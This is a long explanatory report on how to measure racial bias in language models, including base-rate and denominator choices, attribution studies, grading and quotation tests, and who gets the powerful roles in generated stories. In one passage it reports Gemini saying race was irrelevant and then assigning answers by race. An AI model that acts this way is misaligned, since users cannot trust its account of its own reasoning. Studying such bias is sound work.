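The Black share of arrests was far above the Black share of the population, but it didn't differ significantly from either survey figure. Bias in arrests is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between arrests and population for these crimes. Hispanic people made up a significantly larger share of arrests than of the offenders victims described, though some victims couldn't tell whether an offender was Hispanic. Selection also seems to begin before the police act, since the Black share of offenders was 6 points higher in incidents reported to the police than in all incidents.

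The survey relies on victims' perceptions and covers only crimes with a victim to interview, so it can't show whether arrests for drug possession, for example, reflect how many people in each group possess drugs. If 33 percent of the violent offenders in a model's fiction were Black, the model would match the arrest data and come fairly close to the survey. That agreement on violent crime wouldn't justify using arrest data as the reference for other offences.

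### The choice of denominator

A rate divides a count by the number of people who could have been part of it, so two analysts can agree on every event and still find opposite gaps if they divide by different groups. *Disparity Does Not Mean Bias* (Tregle, Nix and Alpert, 2018) examines fatal police shootings in the United States using seven denominators, drawn from the census, a survey of contact with police and arrest records. Dividing by population, encounters with police or total arrests made Black citizens appear more likely than White citizens to be victims, while dividing by arrests for violent crime or weapons offences made them appear less likely.

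In *Is There Evidence of Racial Disparity in Police Use of Deadly Force?*, Cesario, Johnson and Terrill replaced population with 16 estimates of crime rates and found no systematic evidence of a disparity against Black people. They reasoned that population is too broad a denominator because people who commit violent crimes are more likely to face armed officers. But crime estimates based on arrests can have the defect that Knox and colleagues describe. The research methods blog Data Colada raised a similar objection to a finding that Black arrestees were 23.8 percent less likely to be shot. If officers arrest Black people who pose little threat, the average Black arrestee will be less dangerous. Police will then shoot a smaller share of Black arrestees, and the bias in arrests will make the shootings look unbiased.

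Some studies lack a suitable denominator. Knox and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Johnson and colleagues that looked only at fatal shootings, found that most victims were White, and concluded that there was no bias against minorities. That conclusion would follow only if police encountered equal numbers of White and minority civilians. The study has since been retracted, according to a publication list by Mummolo (2024).

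The size of a gap can depend just as heavily on the denominator. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, found that Black people whom New York police had stopped were 1.29 times as likely as White people to experience force. To estimate the ratio for all encounters, including those in which officers see someone and do nothing, they multiplied this figure by a correction for unequal stops:

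correction = (odds that a person whom police stop is Black) ÷ (odds that a person whom police encounter is Black)

In one illustration, a minority makes up 80 percent of stops and 25 percent of encounters. The odds are 4 for stops and 1/3 for encounters, so the correction is their ratio, 12.

Nobody counts encounters, so the researchers used other figures as a substitute. Using the population of the New York area raised the ratio from 1.29 to 13.6. Using a national survey of contact with police raised it to 32.3, or to 16.7 when limited to large metropolitan areas. All three of these ratios are above 10, which supports the direction of the result, but its size depends heavily on the substitute. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose because police often stop people who live elsewhere. Central Park, for instance, is a police precinct with only 25 recorded residents.

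Hiring data can produce the same conflict. In a hypothetical town with 2,000 Black and 8,000 White residents, an employer hires 10 Black and 90 White people. Per resident, the White hiring rate is more than double the Black rate (1.1 against 0.5 percent). But if 40 Black and 600 White people applied, the employer hired 25 percent of the Black applicants and 15 percent of the White ones. The applicant figures are the closer comparison for a model that screens applications, but they would not reflect any discrimination that discouraged Black residents from applying.

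Researchers must also decide whether to count incidents or offenders. In Beck's survey data, Black people were 28.9 percent of violent offenders, but about 25 percent of incidents involved a Black offender, because those incidents had more offenders on average. The same choice arises when a model writes one story per crime, since researchers can count either stories or characters.

### Splitting the data by age, place or income

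A gap between two groups can disappear or reverse when a researcher splits the data into smaller categories. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In the following invented workforce, most White workers are over 40 and most Black workers are younger.

| Age | White workers | White managers | Black workers | Black managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 700 | 42 (6%) |
| 40 and over | 700 | 140 (20%) | 300 | 63 (21%) |
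| All ages | 1,000 | 155 (15.5%) | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) |

Black workers are slightly more likely than White workers to be managers in each age group. Overall, though, White workers are 5 percentage points more likely to be managers, because more of them are older and older workers are much more likely to be managers.

If a prompt asks for stories about 30-year-old workers, the figures for people under 40 are the better reference. If a model then made 5 percent of the White characters and 6 percent of the Black characters managers, it would match the data for their age group, but comparison with the overall figures would suggest that it had reversed the hierarchy. If the prompt doesn't specify an age, the overall figures may be appropriate, but the characters' ages could still differ from those of real workers. A researcher would need to record the characters' ages to tell whether a racial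 gap came from the model's treatment of race or from its choice of ages.

Income and place can both affect racial disparities. Beck cites an earlier US government report that found no statistically significant difference between Black and White people's rates of violent victimisation at any given level of poverty. Much of any difference in the overall rates could therefore come from a larger share of one group living in poverty. The police-force ratios that Zhao and colleagues calculated varied widely across New York, and most of the highest were in wealthy parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn.

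A more detailed figure, such as home ownership by race and income, can understate the full racial gap. Suppose discrimination lowers Black workers' pay, and low pay makes it harder to buy a home. Comparing Black and White people with equal pay would leave out the part of the housing gap that discrimination caused through wages, though it could still show whether race matters among people with the same income.

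### Old national figures and worldwide models

Reference figures also go out of date, as the recent change in the American wealth gap showed. A researcher testing a model in 2026 may have only figures several years old. The sources that Zheng and colleagues list include the 2020 American census and the 2022 Brazilian census. A model can also reflect an earlier period than the reference figures do, because much of its training text may be years or decades old.

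Many countries have no suitable racial data. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 places and found usable figures on race or ethnicity for only five, compared with 11 for religion. They kept each country's own categories instead of using a single list, because a category in one census may have no equivalent in another. This makes comparisons within a country more reliable, but it leaves no common racial hierarchy for judging a model worldwide.

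The same model may give different answers in different languages, so using American figures for all users doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reference. In Chen and colleagues' *Cross-Care*, Llama 2 models tended to associate diseases with Black people in English and Spanish and with White people in Chinese and French. Qwen 1.5 models, trained mostly on English and Chinese, tended to associate diseases with Asian people in those two languages and with Black people in Spanish and French. The researchers had no good explanation for the pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that prompting in a country's own language brought answers modestly closer to local opinion, but models still matched Western countries better.

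### Group rates and individual people

Even an accurate, current rate describes a group, and most of its members may not fit the pattern it suggests. In the 2025 American workforce data, about 9 percent of Black workers and 14 percent of White workers were managers, so race alone is a poor guide to who is a manager. If a résumé shows ten years of running a department, the group rate is no reason to doubt it.

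Economists call treating people according to the average of their group "statistical discrimination." Its defenders can argue that a group average slightly improves predictions when little else is known. That requires accurate averages, and police records show how discrimination can distort them. Knox and colleagues also reject the idea that the practice is harmless. They call it racial profiling when officers stop someone because of beliefs about a racial group rather than the person's actions.

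Fiction differs because an invented character has no true race for the model to get wrong. As Zheng and colleagues argue, no single story can therefore be an error, and a reference applies only to the pattern across many stories. For example, a thousand crime stories in which nearly every burglar is Black would be evidence of amplification.

### Judgements without a base rate

Some base rates exist in principle but are hard to obtain. For more than two-thirds of the diseases in *Cross-Care*, published studies reported prevalence too inconsistently for reliable comparison. Better health surveys could fill those gaps.

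A reference figure for the causes of failed exams is harder to establish. A student may have studied too little for a test that was also unusually difficult, and the student and teacher may disagree about which mattered more. A survey of study hours wouldn't give the proportion of failures due to low effort, because it couldn't show how many of the students who failed would have passed with more work. A survey of teachers could still show whether a model exaggerates or reverses teachers' judgements, but it couldn't establish why the students failed.

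## Whom do models credit for success and blame for failure?

The distinction between internal and external causes comes from the psychologist Fritz Heider, who argued in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) that people constantly work out why others act as they do. The distinction became the core of attribution theory. Bernard Weiner later applied it to achievement and proposed the four causes that Raj and colleagues used in their test: effort, ability, task difficulty and luck.

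The four causes also differ in how stable and controllable they are. Ability and difficulty are fairly stable, so the same result is likely next time, while effort and luck can change. People also control their effort more than their ability. Low effort and low ability are both internal explanations for a failed exam, but a teacher who blames effort may recommend more study, while one who blames ability may recommend an easier course.

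### How people explain the behaviour of other groups

In 1979 Thomas Pettigrew proposed that people make an "ultimate attribution error" about groups they don't belong to. They blame an outsider's bad behaviour on character, but explain away good behaviour by calling the person an exception or by crediting luck or a special advantage, unusual motivation, or the situation. They judge members of their own group more generously.

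Pettigrew relied on three earlier studies, one of which concerned race. In that study, a 1976 experiment, B. L. Duncan showed White students one person giving another an ambiguous shove. The students tended to attribute the shove to a violent disposition when the person shoving was Black, and to circumstances when that person was White. Because the observers were White, the result could reflect loyalty to their own group or a stereotype that Black observers might share.

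Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found limited support for Pettigrew's idea. People tended to give their own group more credit for good acts and less blame for bad ones. They also attributed outsiders' failures to low ability more often. These patterns appeared on only some measures.

The direction of the bias can also depend on who is judging. Hunter and Stringer (1999), in *Attributional Bias and Identity in a Conflict Region*, studied religion in Northern Ireland, where Catholics had lower status than Protestants. They asked 114 schoolboys to explain helpful and unhelpful acts by people with recognisably Protestant or Catholic names. Catholic boys chose internal causes for 60 percent of good acts by Catholics and 52 percent of good acts by Protestants. For bad acts, they did so 42 percent of the time for Catholics and 48 percent for Protestants. Protestant boys barely distinguished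 between the groups, choosing internal causes for 64 percent of good acts by Protestants, 62 percent of good acts by Catholics, and 50 percent of bad acts by either.

This makes human judgements harder to use as a reference. If a model chose internal causes 5 percentage points more often for Protestants' good acts than for Catholics', it would exaggerate the Protestant boys' 2-point gap and reverse the Catholic boys' 8-point gap. The Protestant boys' gap is also too small to be statistically reliable.

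People also explain inequality between whole groups. Lewry and Lombrozo (2026), reviewing this research, give the example of the American racial wealth gap, which some people attribute to structural causes, such as discriminatory lending, and others to individual causes, such as work ethic. The researchers distinguish judgements about what caused an outcome from judgements about who is morally to blame, since a baby can break a vase without deserving blame. Likewise, a model that attributes a person's failure to low ability, an internal cause, is not necessarily blaming that person.

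A language model doesn't belong to a racial group, so Pettigrew's theory makes no direct prediction about it. But if a model learned from writers who favoured White people in this way, it should attribute White people's successes more to internal causes and their failures more to external ones.

### The test in *Talent or Luck?*

Raj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 400 sentence templates, with 20 successes and 20 failures in each of ten areas of life, including education, sport, healthcare and law. They filled the templates with names and group labels to make about 140,000 prompts covering gender, race, religion and nationality. The six racial groups were White, Black, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic, with five male and five female names for each.

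They tested three open models, Aya Expanse, Qwen and Llama 3.3, which have 8, 32 and 70 billion adjustable internal numbers respectively. All three are far weaker than today's leading models. For each prompt, the researchers combined the probabilities of the four explanations into one score:

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

A positive score means the model leans towards internal causes, and a negative score means external ones. A high score is favourable after a success, because the person gets the credit, and unfavourable after a failure.

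The researchers presented each person alone, then alongside a second person with the same outcome. They calculated the second person's effect by subtracting the paired score from the solo score. Here is an invented example in which a Black student and a White student both fail an exam.

| | Low effort | Low ability | Difficult task | Bad luck | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black student, alone | 35% | 20% | 30% | 15% | 0.10 |
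| Black student, paired | 40% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.30 |
| White student, alone | 25% | 15% | 40% | 20% | −0.20 |
| White student, paired | 35% | 20% | 30% | 15% | 0.10 |

The Black student's shift is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. The minus sign means the model explains the failure more internally when the other student is present, so the Black student gets more blame. After a success, a shift of −0.20 would mean more credit. The White student's shift is −0.30, a larger move towards blame, but the model blames the Black student more than the White student in both conditions.

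In a third setting, an observer offers an explanation, such as bad luck, before the model gives its own. Raj and colleagues compared answers when the observer's identity was stated and when it was not. Stating it often changed the model's answer, but the paper gives conflicting summaries of which models were most affected. It was the larger models in one summary and Aya, the smallest, in another.

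### Mixed results

The clearest differences were between models. Aya attributed both successes and failures mostly to difficulty and luck, while Qwen and Llama relied most on effort. In a separate comparison of three Llama models, the larger ones favoured internal causes more, and the trend looked similar for race, religion and nationality.

The results for race were mixed. Raj and colleagues report that when prompts described two people, Qwen attributed White people's successes more to internal causes in media, economics and the arts, and East Asian people's successes more to external causes. In sport, it gave more internal explanations for both Black and White people. These results broadly fit the researchers' expectation that dominant groups would receive more credit, though the credit given to Black athletes could also reflect a stereotype about sporting talent.

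The results for failure fit the pattern less well. Qwen attributed White people's failures more to internal causes across several areas, and East Asian people's failures less. By the researchers' reading, Qwen therefore gave White people more credit and more blame, and East Asian people less of both. The researchers based their verdict of reversal on the result for White people's failures.

That pattern doesn't clearly favour either group. Suppose, with invented scores, that White people have a d of 0.40 for success and 0.30 for failure, while East Asian people have 0.20 and 0.10. The model treats White people as more responsible for both their successes and their failures, but credit exceeds blame by 0.10 for both groups. Someone who used the model only to explain failures would still get harsher judgments of White people.

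### Does the evidence show a reversal?

Whether the results count as a reversal depends on which score the researchers used. Besides the shift, they define a second score that directly compares two people in the same prompt. It is positive when the first person receives more internal explanations than the second. In the exam example, the Black student's score would be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, showing more blame than the White student received. The White student's larger shift could therefore suggest harsher treatment even though the direct comparison shows the opposite.

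Raj and colleagues call both scores, the shift and the direct comparison, an "attribution gap". They introduce the direct comparison in an appendix and then discuss charts of Qwen's answers, taking negative numbers to mean that the explanations were more internal. That is correct if the charts show the shift. If they show the direct comparison, negative numbers mean that the explanations were less internal, and Qwen gave White people less credit and less blame. Charts of the shift would show only how a companion changed the explanations, not which person the model blamed more.

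The main results also weaken the case for a reversal between Black and White people. Raj and colleagues report that all three models attributed failures more to internal causes for Black, White and Hispanic people when a second person was present. A change in the same direction for Black and White people can't reverse their order unless it is larger for one group, and the paper doesn't report the average scores by race needed to check this. The researchers judged the direction of the changes from colour-coded charts.

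For each model, they ran 240 tests on race, one for each combination of racial group, gender, area of life and outcome. Each test checked whether a group's score differed from zero, which would show a lean towards internal or external causes. The tests did not compare the groups with each other. Between 80 and 87 percent of the results remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but if a model gave all six groups a score of 0.30, every test could be significant without any racial gap.

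The score also combines effort with ability, which Raj and colleagues acknowledge could hide stereotypes. A model could attribute one group's successes to talent and another's to hard work, and both groups would get the same d. According to Pettigrew, people can explain away an outsider's success by stressing the outsider's unusual motivation, but this score counts that explanation as full credit.

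Some of the answer choices also blur the internal and external categories. For a student who failed to qualify for a mathematics competition, the "difficult task" option is that the questions were "beyond her current level", which could also suggest low ability. Some failure sentences already imply the cause. In one, a person "forgot to submit her essay before the deadline", which makes a difficult task an unlikely explanation for anyone. These problems affect every group's prompts, so they needn't create a racial gap, but they make the absolute scores hard to interpret.

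Small differences between groups could also come from the phrasing of the prompt. When the researchers replaced "X, a ..." with "X, who is ..." in prompts about nationality, Llama chose the same explanation 88 to 97 percent of the time in most comparisons. The lowest figure was 80 percent, for African people in sport.

Several of Raj and colleagues' results don't fit their conclusion that the models favour dominant groups and give marginalised groups less credit and more blame. White men described alone received mostly external explanations, as did Black men. Models often attributed the failures of French, German and Japanese people to internal causes, although none of these is an obviously marginalised nationality. In comparisons between two people of the same gender, the differences were close to zero. Larger gaps appeared between men and women of different races, such as East Asian men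 and Hispanic women, but those comparisons can't separate the effect of race from that of gender.

Raj and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's limitations section, where they write that the test can show only consistency, asymmetry or agreement with known social biases because it has no correct answers. The test therefore can't show whether models amplify, mirror or dampen real-world racial hierarchies. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these models' explanations can vary with race and that the variation doesn't consistently favour White people.

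### Who solved the problem?

Forcing a model to choose between students shows the direction of its bias more clearly. Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025), in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, showed models a problem with one correct and one incorrect answer. The model had to decide whether each answer came from a White, Black or Asian student. They used 100 problems each in mathematics, coding and common sense, all of which the tested model could reliably solve, and shuffled the order of the answers and the groups.

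For each group, they took the percentage of correct answers the model assigned to it and subtracted the percentage of incorrect ones. The table shows the group with the largest gap in each direction, in percentage points. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned correct mathematics answers to White students 60 points more often than incorrect ones.

| Model | Maths, correct | Maths, incorrect | Coding, correct | Coding, incorrect | Common sense, correct | Common sense, incorrect |
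|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Asian 14 | Black 21 | Asian 57 | White 46 | White 40 | Asian 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | White 60 | Black 36 | Asian 10 | Black 10 | White 12 | Black 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | White 14 | Black 20 | Asian 18 | Black 28 | Asian 19 | Black 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | White 22 | Black 28 | Asian 28 | Black 42 | White 8 | Black 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | White 36 | Black 38 | Asian 22 | White 16 | White 14 | Black 10 |

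Black students had the strongest link to incorrect answers in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and never had the strongest link to correct ones. This pattern resembles the familiar stereotype about intellectual ability, though the order of White and Asian students changed with the task. The smallest gaps deserve little weight, because if a model chose among the three groups at random for each of 100 problems, the largest gap would still average about 7 points.

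On coding problems, GPT-4o associated correct answers with Asian students and incorrect ones with White students. It rarely assigned either kind to Black students, which in this report's terms is closer to erasure than to reversal. This measure can miss that pattern because subtracting one low percentage from another gives a small gap.

These results don't show that the models amplified a real difference in test scores. Suppose 60 percent of White students and 50 percent of Black students can solve a problem. If one student from each group tries it and only one succeeds, that student will be White 60 percent of the time. A model that always picked the more likely student would choose the White student every time. Zhou and Di Eugenio used a setting that makes models give their most probable answer, so a slight preference could have produced a very large gap. The problem and the two answers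 also contain no information about race, so equal treatment is the more natural baseline.

Although refusing wasn't a listed option, GPT-4o refused 14 percent of the mathematics questions and 28 percent of the coding questions when the choices named racial groups. When the researchers instead used names typical of each group, no model refused, and the patterns were similar. Asking for an explanation generally reduced the gaps, but Gemini sometimes wrote that race was irrelevant and then assigned the answers by race.

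In a second experiment, models graded identical work under different student names and ethnicities, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. In mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same solution a higher mark for a Black student than for a White student in 8 percent of cases, but this preference wasn't statistically significant. Its marks were also unstable in general. It changed 17 percent of mathematics marks when the student's race changed, and 9 percent when only a meaningless placeholder changed.

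The clearest grading differences were in essays, where GPT-4o and Llama each gave Hispanic students higher marks than Asian students for 13.3 percent of identical essays. All the essay percentages fit a sample of only 30, which would make this four essays. Still, the two experiments differ, and a model that guesses that a Black student wrote the wrong answer won't necessarily give a Black student a lower mark for the same work.

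### Who wrote the quotation?

Quotations have known authors, so researchers can check whether a model gives credit to the right person. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. One set of 7,656 quotations had equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Latino authors. Another set of 7,964 had equal numbers of Black and White men and women.

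Differences in fame could have explained any racial gap. In the original collection, 82 percent of authors were White, and the most famous groups had more than three times as many Google results as the least famous. Models also identified famous authors more accurately. Berman and colleagues therefore matched authors from different groups by the number of Google results for their names, which made the groups' average fame almost identical.

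A racial gap in accuracy remained after matching. GPT-5.1 and Claude correctly identified only 21 to 23 percent of the authors in the four-group set, and their accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for White authors than for Black authors. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors. In the other set, every model was most accurate for White men and least accurate for Black women.

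The researchers also asked models to summarise the context of a quotation without asking for the author's name, then repeated the request with the correct author included in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that named no author in the first case and the percentage that failed to name the correct author in the second.

| Model and prompt | White | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
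| GPT-5.1, quotation only | 47.5% | 56.1% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.1, author supplied | 4.2% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, quotation only | 55.7% | 64.2% | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, author supplied | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, quotation only | 30.3% | 35.9% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, author supplied | 17.6% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 26.3% |

When given only the quotation, all three models left out White authors least often and Asian authors most often. This order fits the earlier axis of perceived Americanness better than the axis of status, on which Asian Americans rank above Black Americans. Adding the author's name to the prompt removed White authors' advantage in Claude, which suggests that Claude's gap came mainly from failing to recall the authors. In Llama 4, White authors kept a clear advantage even with the name in the prompt, so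 a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the gap.

The fame matching gave the groups nearly equal average Google results, but individual authors in a match typically differed by a factor of about two. Google counts can also combine several people with the same name. As a check, the researchers counted names in Dolma, a large public collection of text for training language models. These counts agreed fairly closely with the Google counts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.77 in the two sets, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

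A famous person's name can appear often without a particular quotation, so Berman and colleagues searched for 3,188 exact quotations by Black and White authors together with each author's name. The average number of results was almost the same for White men and Black women, although models identified White men much more accurately. How often the names and quotations appear together online therefore doesn't seem to explain that gap.

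This check didn't include Asian or Latino authors, whose gaps with White authors were often larger. It counted web pages Google could find, which may differ from each model's training text, and it missed shortened or reworded quotations. Translation could be another factor, since a quotation from Spanish or Chinese may circulate in several English versions.

Berman and colleagues give a reason not to match authors from the start on how often their names appear with their quotations. If writers name non-White authors less often than equally famous White authors when repeating their words, this matching would remove that inequality from the results. Matching by fame alone keeps the inequality in, so the test measures the combined effect of the training text and the model. To measure only what the model adds, researchers would have to match authors on both fame and how often their names appear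 with the quotations.

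## Who gets the powerful and the powerless roles in generated stories?

A prompt for a story about a doctor treating a patient fixes two roles but not who fills them. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) examined who filled such roles in 500,000 very short stories set in the United States. The stories date from the second half of 2023 and come from five models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2.

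No prompt mentioned race. The researchers chose 50 everyday scenarios (15 school subjects, 15 occupations, and 20 situations between partners, friends or siblings) and wrote each in two versions, one neutral and one with a power difference. In the science scenario, the neutral story is about a student who excels in class, and the unequal one is about a star student who mentors a struggling one. Other unequal pairs include a doctor and a patient, and two partners on a date where one pays the bill. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of the 100 prompts.

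Most characters had only a first name, so the researchers estimated race by fractional counting. They took voter records for 27 million people in Florida, who had stated their own race, and calculated what share of each name's bearers belonged to each group. A group's share of the characters is the average of those figures:

group's share = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of characters, and ℓ is the share of people with a character's name who belong to the group. In Florida, 83.1 percent of Sarahs are White, so a character called Sarah adds 0.831 to the White total and a combined 0.169 to the totals for the other groups. The voter records have no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated those shares from the countries of people listed on Wikipedia.

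### Who appears when nobody holds power

For the neutral stories, Shieh and colleagues calculated a representation ratio:

representation ratio = (group's share of characters) ÷ (group's share of the census)

White characters made up a larger share of the models' stories than White people do of the population, while minority groups were underrepresented. A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of characters equals its share of the population. For White characters, the median ratio across the five models ranged from 1.25 in school stories to 1.34 in work stories. For minority groups, the medians ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in work stories.

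The figure of 0.66 overstates how well Pacific Islanders were represented. Both they and Native Americans were closer to being erased from the stories than to being under-represented by a third. The models used almost no names with more than a 24 percent chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander, so the group's total comes almost entirely from small fractions of common names. For Native Americans, the equivalent threshold was 10 percent. Only 109 of the 500,000 stories contained the term "Native American", and in 68 of those it was a topic in a history lesson.

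Shieh and colleagues compared every setting with the census because existing inequalities have already shaped who takes a subject or holds a job. Their supplement also lists school enrolment and workforce figures, which allow a rough check of how much the choice of baseline matters.

A ratio of 1.25 means about 74 percent of the characters in school stories were White. White children make up 45.3 percent of American public school pupils and at most 55.3 percent in any of the specialised subjects listed. Measured against pupils instead of the census, the ratio rises to between 1.33 and 1.62. In work stories, about 79 percent of the characters were White. The matching occupations average 74.8 percent White, but that figure includes White Hispanic workers, whom the census share leaves out. Without them, the share is between 62 and 75 percent, and the ratio falls to between 1.05 and 1.27. White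 characters remain over-represented either way, though some comparisons of other models with workforce data have not found this.

### Star students and struggling students

Once a story has a stronger and a weaker character, the researchers use a second measure:

subordination ratio = (group's share of weaker characters) ÷ (group's share of stronger characters)

A ratio of 1 means the group fills both roles equally often, and a higher ratio means its members more often need help. The table gives the counts for some common names in school stories.

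| Name | Estimated share of bearers in the group | Excels, no second character | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 83.1% White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 88.0% White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 72.3% Latina | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 86.9% Latino | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 73.4% Black | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
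| Amari | 86.4% Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Priya | 68.2% Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Ahmed | 71.2% Middle Eastern | 0 | 0 | 134 | none |

The five models wrote 75,000 school stories with a star and a struggling student. Maria was the struggling student in 18.1 percent of them and the star in 0.5 percent, a ratio of 37. Sarah was the struggling student in 7.9 percent and the star in 14.6 percent. Maria's ratio was lower elsewhere, at 12 in work stories and 1.6 in stories about partners, friends and siblings. Across all settings, each of the five models made Maria the weaker character between 6 and 17 times as often as the stronger one.

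To test whole groups, the researchers kept only names whose likelihood of belonging to the group was above a cut-off, calculated the ratio at every cut-off from 1 to 100 percent, and took the median. They did this for each combination of four minority groups, two genders, three settings and five models, which gave 120 results. The minority group was mostly in the weaker role in 104 of them. White characters were mostly in the weaker role in one of 30 results.

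Amari and Priya are the exceptions among the most common names. Only PaLM 2 wrote them as star students, and it seems to have used Amari as a stock name for a good pupil. Priya's advantage disappeared in work stories, where she was the weaker character 490 times and never the stronger one.

A single name, Amari, reverses the overall total. Across all settings, the five most common distinctively Black names appear 1,340 times in stronger roles and 453 times in weaker ones, which would suggest that the models favoured Black characters. Without Amari, the totals are 89 and 450. The 104 of 120 figure is a better summary because it counts results for each model separately, so one model's frequent use of one name can't outweigh everything else.

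### Is it amplification?

The census comparison uses real-world data, but the subordination ratio is tested only against 1, the value at which a group fills both roles equally often. The ratio therefore shows which group more often gets the weaker role, but not whether the imbalance is larger than in real classrooms and hospitals, where groups don't fill both roles equally either.

In a short 2025 version of the paper, Shieh and colleagues nonetheless write that the bias far exceeds real-world inequities, and support this partly with subordination ratios. *Nature Communications* published a journal version in 2026. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites it as suggesting that popular models may amplify harmful stereotypes up to a thousandfold.

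For some names, arithmetic alone makes amplification likely. Maria's ratio is 37. Even if every struggling student in America were Latino, Latinos would have to be under 3 percent of star students to produce a real ratio that high. They are 28.5 percent of public-school pupils, and their lowest share in any subject that Shieh and colleagues list is 11.6 percent, in Advanced Placement computer science, a college-level course. Unless real Marias do far worse at school than other Latino students, the models exaggerated. This argument doesn't work for Jamal, whose ratio is 5.3. A real ratio of that size could arise if, say, Black pupils were 32 percent of struggling students and 6 percent of stars, and only data on achievement could rule that out.

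For Asian characters, comparison with a suitable real-world baseline might change the conclusion. Asian Americans are 22.4 percent of doctors and 6.3 percent of the population. If patients resemble the population, the real subordination ratio for a doctor and a patient is about 0.28, which means Asian Americans are heavily overrepresented in the powerful role. The ratio is 1.6 for Black people and 2.7 for Hispanic people. A model that usually made the Asian character the patient would therefore reverse the real order, while one that usually made the Hispanic character the patient could be matching it. Shieh and colleagues don't report ratios for each occupation, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

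The missing reference data would have to cover both people in each pair. For the school stories, it could be grades by race in each subject or records of who tutors whom. Hospitals could report the race of doctors and of the patients they treat, and employers could report the race of mentors and new staff. For couples, household surveys would need to record each partner's race, who pays, and who does the chores. A researcher could then calculate a gap ratio from these figures.

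### Ratios in the hundreds

Some of the published ratios are very large, such as the median of 1,308.6 for Latino boys in Claude's school stories. Ratios this large are calculated from only a handful of characters in the stronger role, and sometimes from none.

In Claude's 50,000 stories with a power difference, Juan was the weaker character 1,380 times and the stronger one once. If he had been the stronger one ten times, the ratio would have dropped from 1,380 to 138, but the difference between his shares of weaker and stronger roles would have dropped only from 2.76 to 2.74 percentage points.

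When the count for one role is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the researchers use Laplace smoothing, which usually means adding 1 to both counts. Claude made Priya the weaker character 306 times and never the stronger one, so add-one smoothing gives 307 ÷ 1 = 307. One story with a powerful Priya would have halved this to about 154. Ten times as many stories with the same pattern would have raised it to 3,061, although the model's behaviour would be the same. The size of the ratio therefore depends partly on how many stories the researchers generated.

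Taking the median over 100 cut-offs offers limited protection, because the same few names can determine the result at most cut-offs. The direction of the result is much more reliable than its size. With 1,380 appearances against one, chance doesn't plausibly explain Juan's position.

### The word "American"

In a Claude story that Shieh and colleagues reproduce, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and John helps her with Spanish, her native language. Characters named Ahmed and Priya also tend to arrive from abroad. On Zou and Cheryan's two axes, status and foreignness, the roles follow foreignness as much as status. That would explain why characters with Asian names get the less powerful role even though Americans grant Asian people fairly high prestige. The evidence on plots is weaker than the evidence on names, because two of the researchers coded only 24 stories for stereotypes and at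 first agreed on 75 percent of their judgements.

The prompts may have encouraged these plots. Every prompt calls the stronger character "American" and leaves the other's nationality open. A model could contrast the two by making the second character a foreigner, and so give that character a foreign name.

Nguyen and colleagues then searched the same stories for nationalities instead of names. The weaker character had a nationality other than American 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times, a ratio of 61.5. Italians made up 42 percent of the stronger non-American characters, nearly all of them in stories about cooking Italian food. No stronger character had an African nationality.

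The weaker roles also varied by country. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine were new employees mentored by an American software developer in 59 percent of their appearances. Characters from a group of countries that included Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria were an American doctor's patients in 57.5 percent of theirs. Characters from France, Japan or Brazil were usually friends or partners. Russians and Ukrainians were grouped with Indians, so this hierarchy of nations doesn't coincide with a racial one.

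Foreign characters were very rare in the neutral stories. Nguyen and colleagues compare a figure of 1.8 percent with the 14.3 percent of Americans born abroad, but the 1.8 percent covers only neutral stories that mention another country. Of all 250,000 neutral stories, 210 (less than 0.1 percent) had a character with a stated foreign nationality. Stories often leave out a character's origins, so the true number of immigrant characters could be higher.

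To test the effect of "American", the researchers had a newer but small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, write 292,500 stories in which the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn. The weaker character had a different nationality in only 172 stories. This happened in 1.4 percent of stories when the stronger character came from the United States, compared with an average of about 0.05 percent for the other countries. Naming a country in the prompt is therefore not enough to make the weaker character a foreigner, and the pattern seems to occur mainly in stories about Americans.

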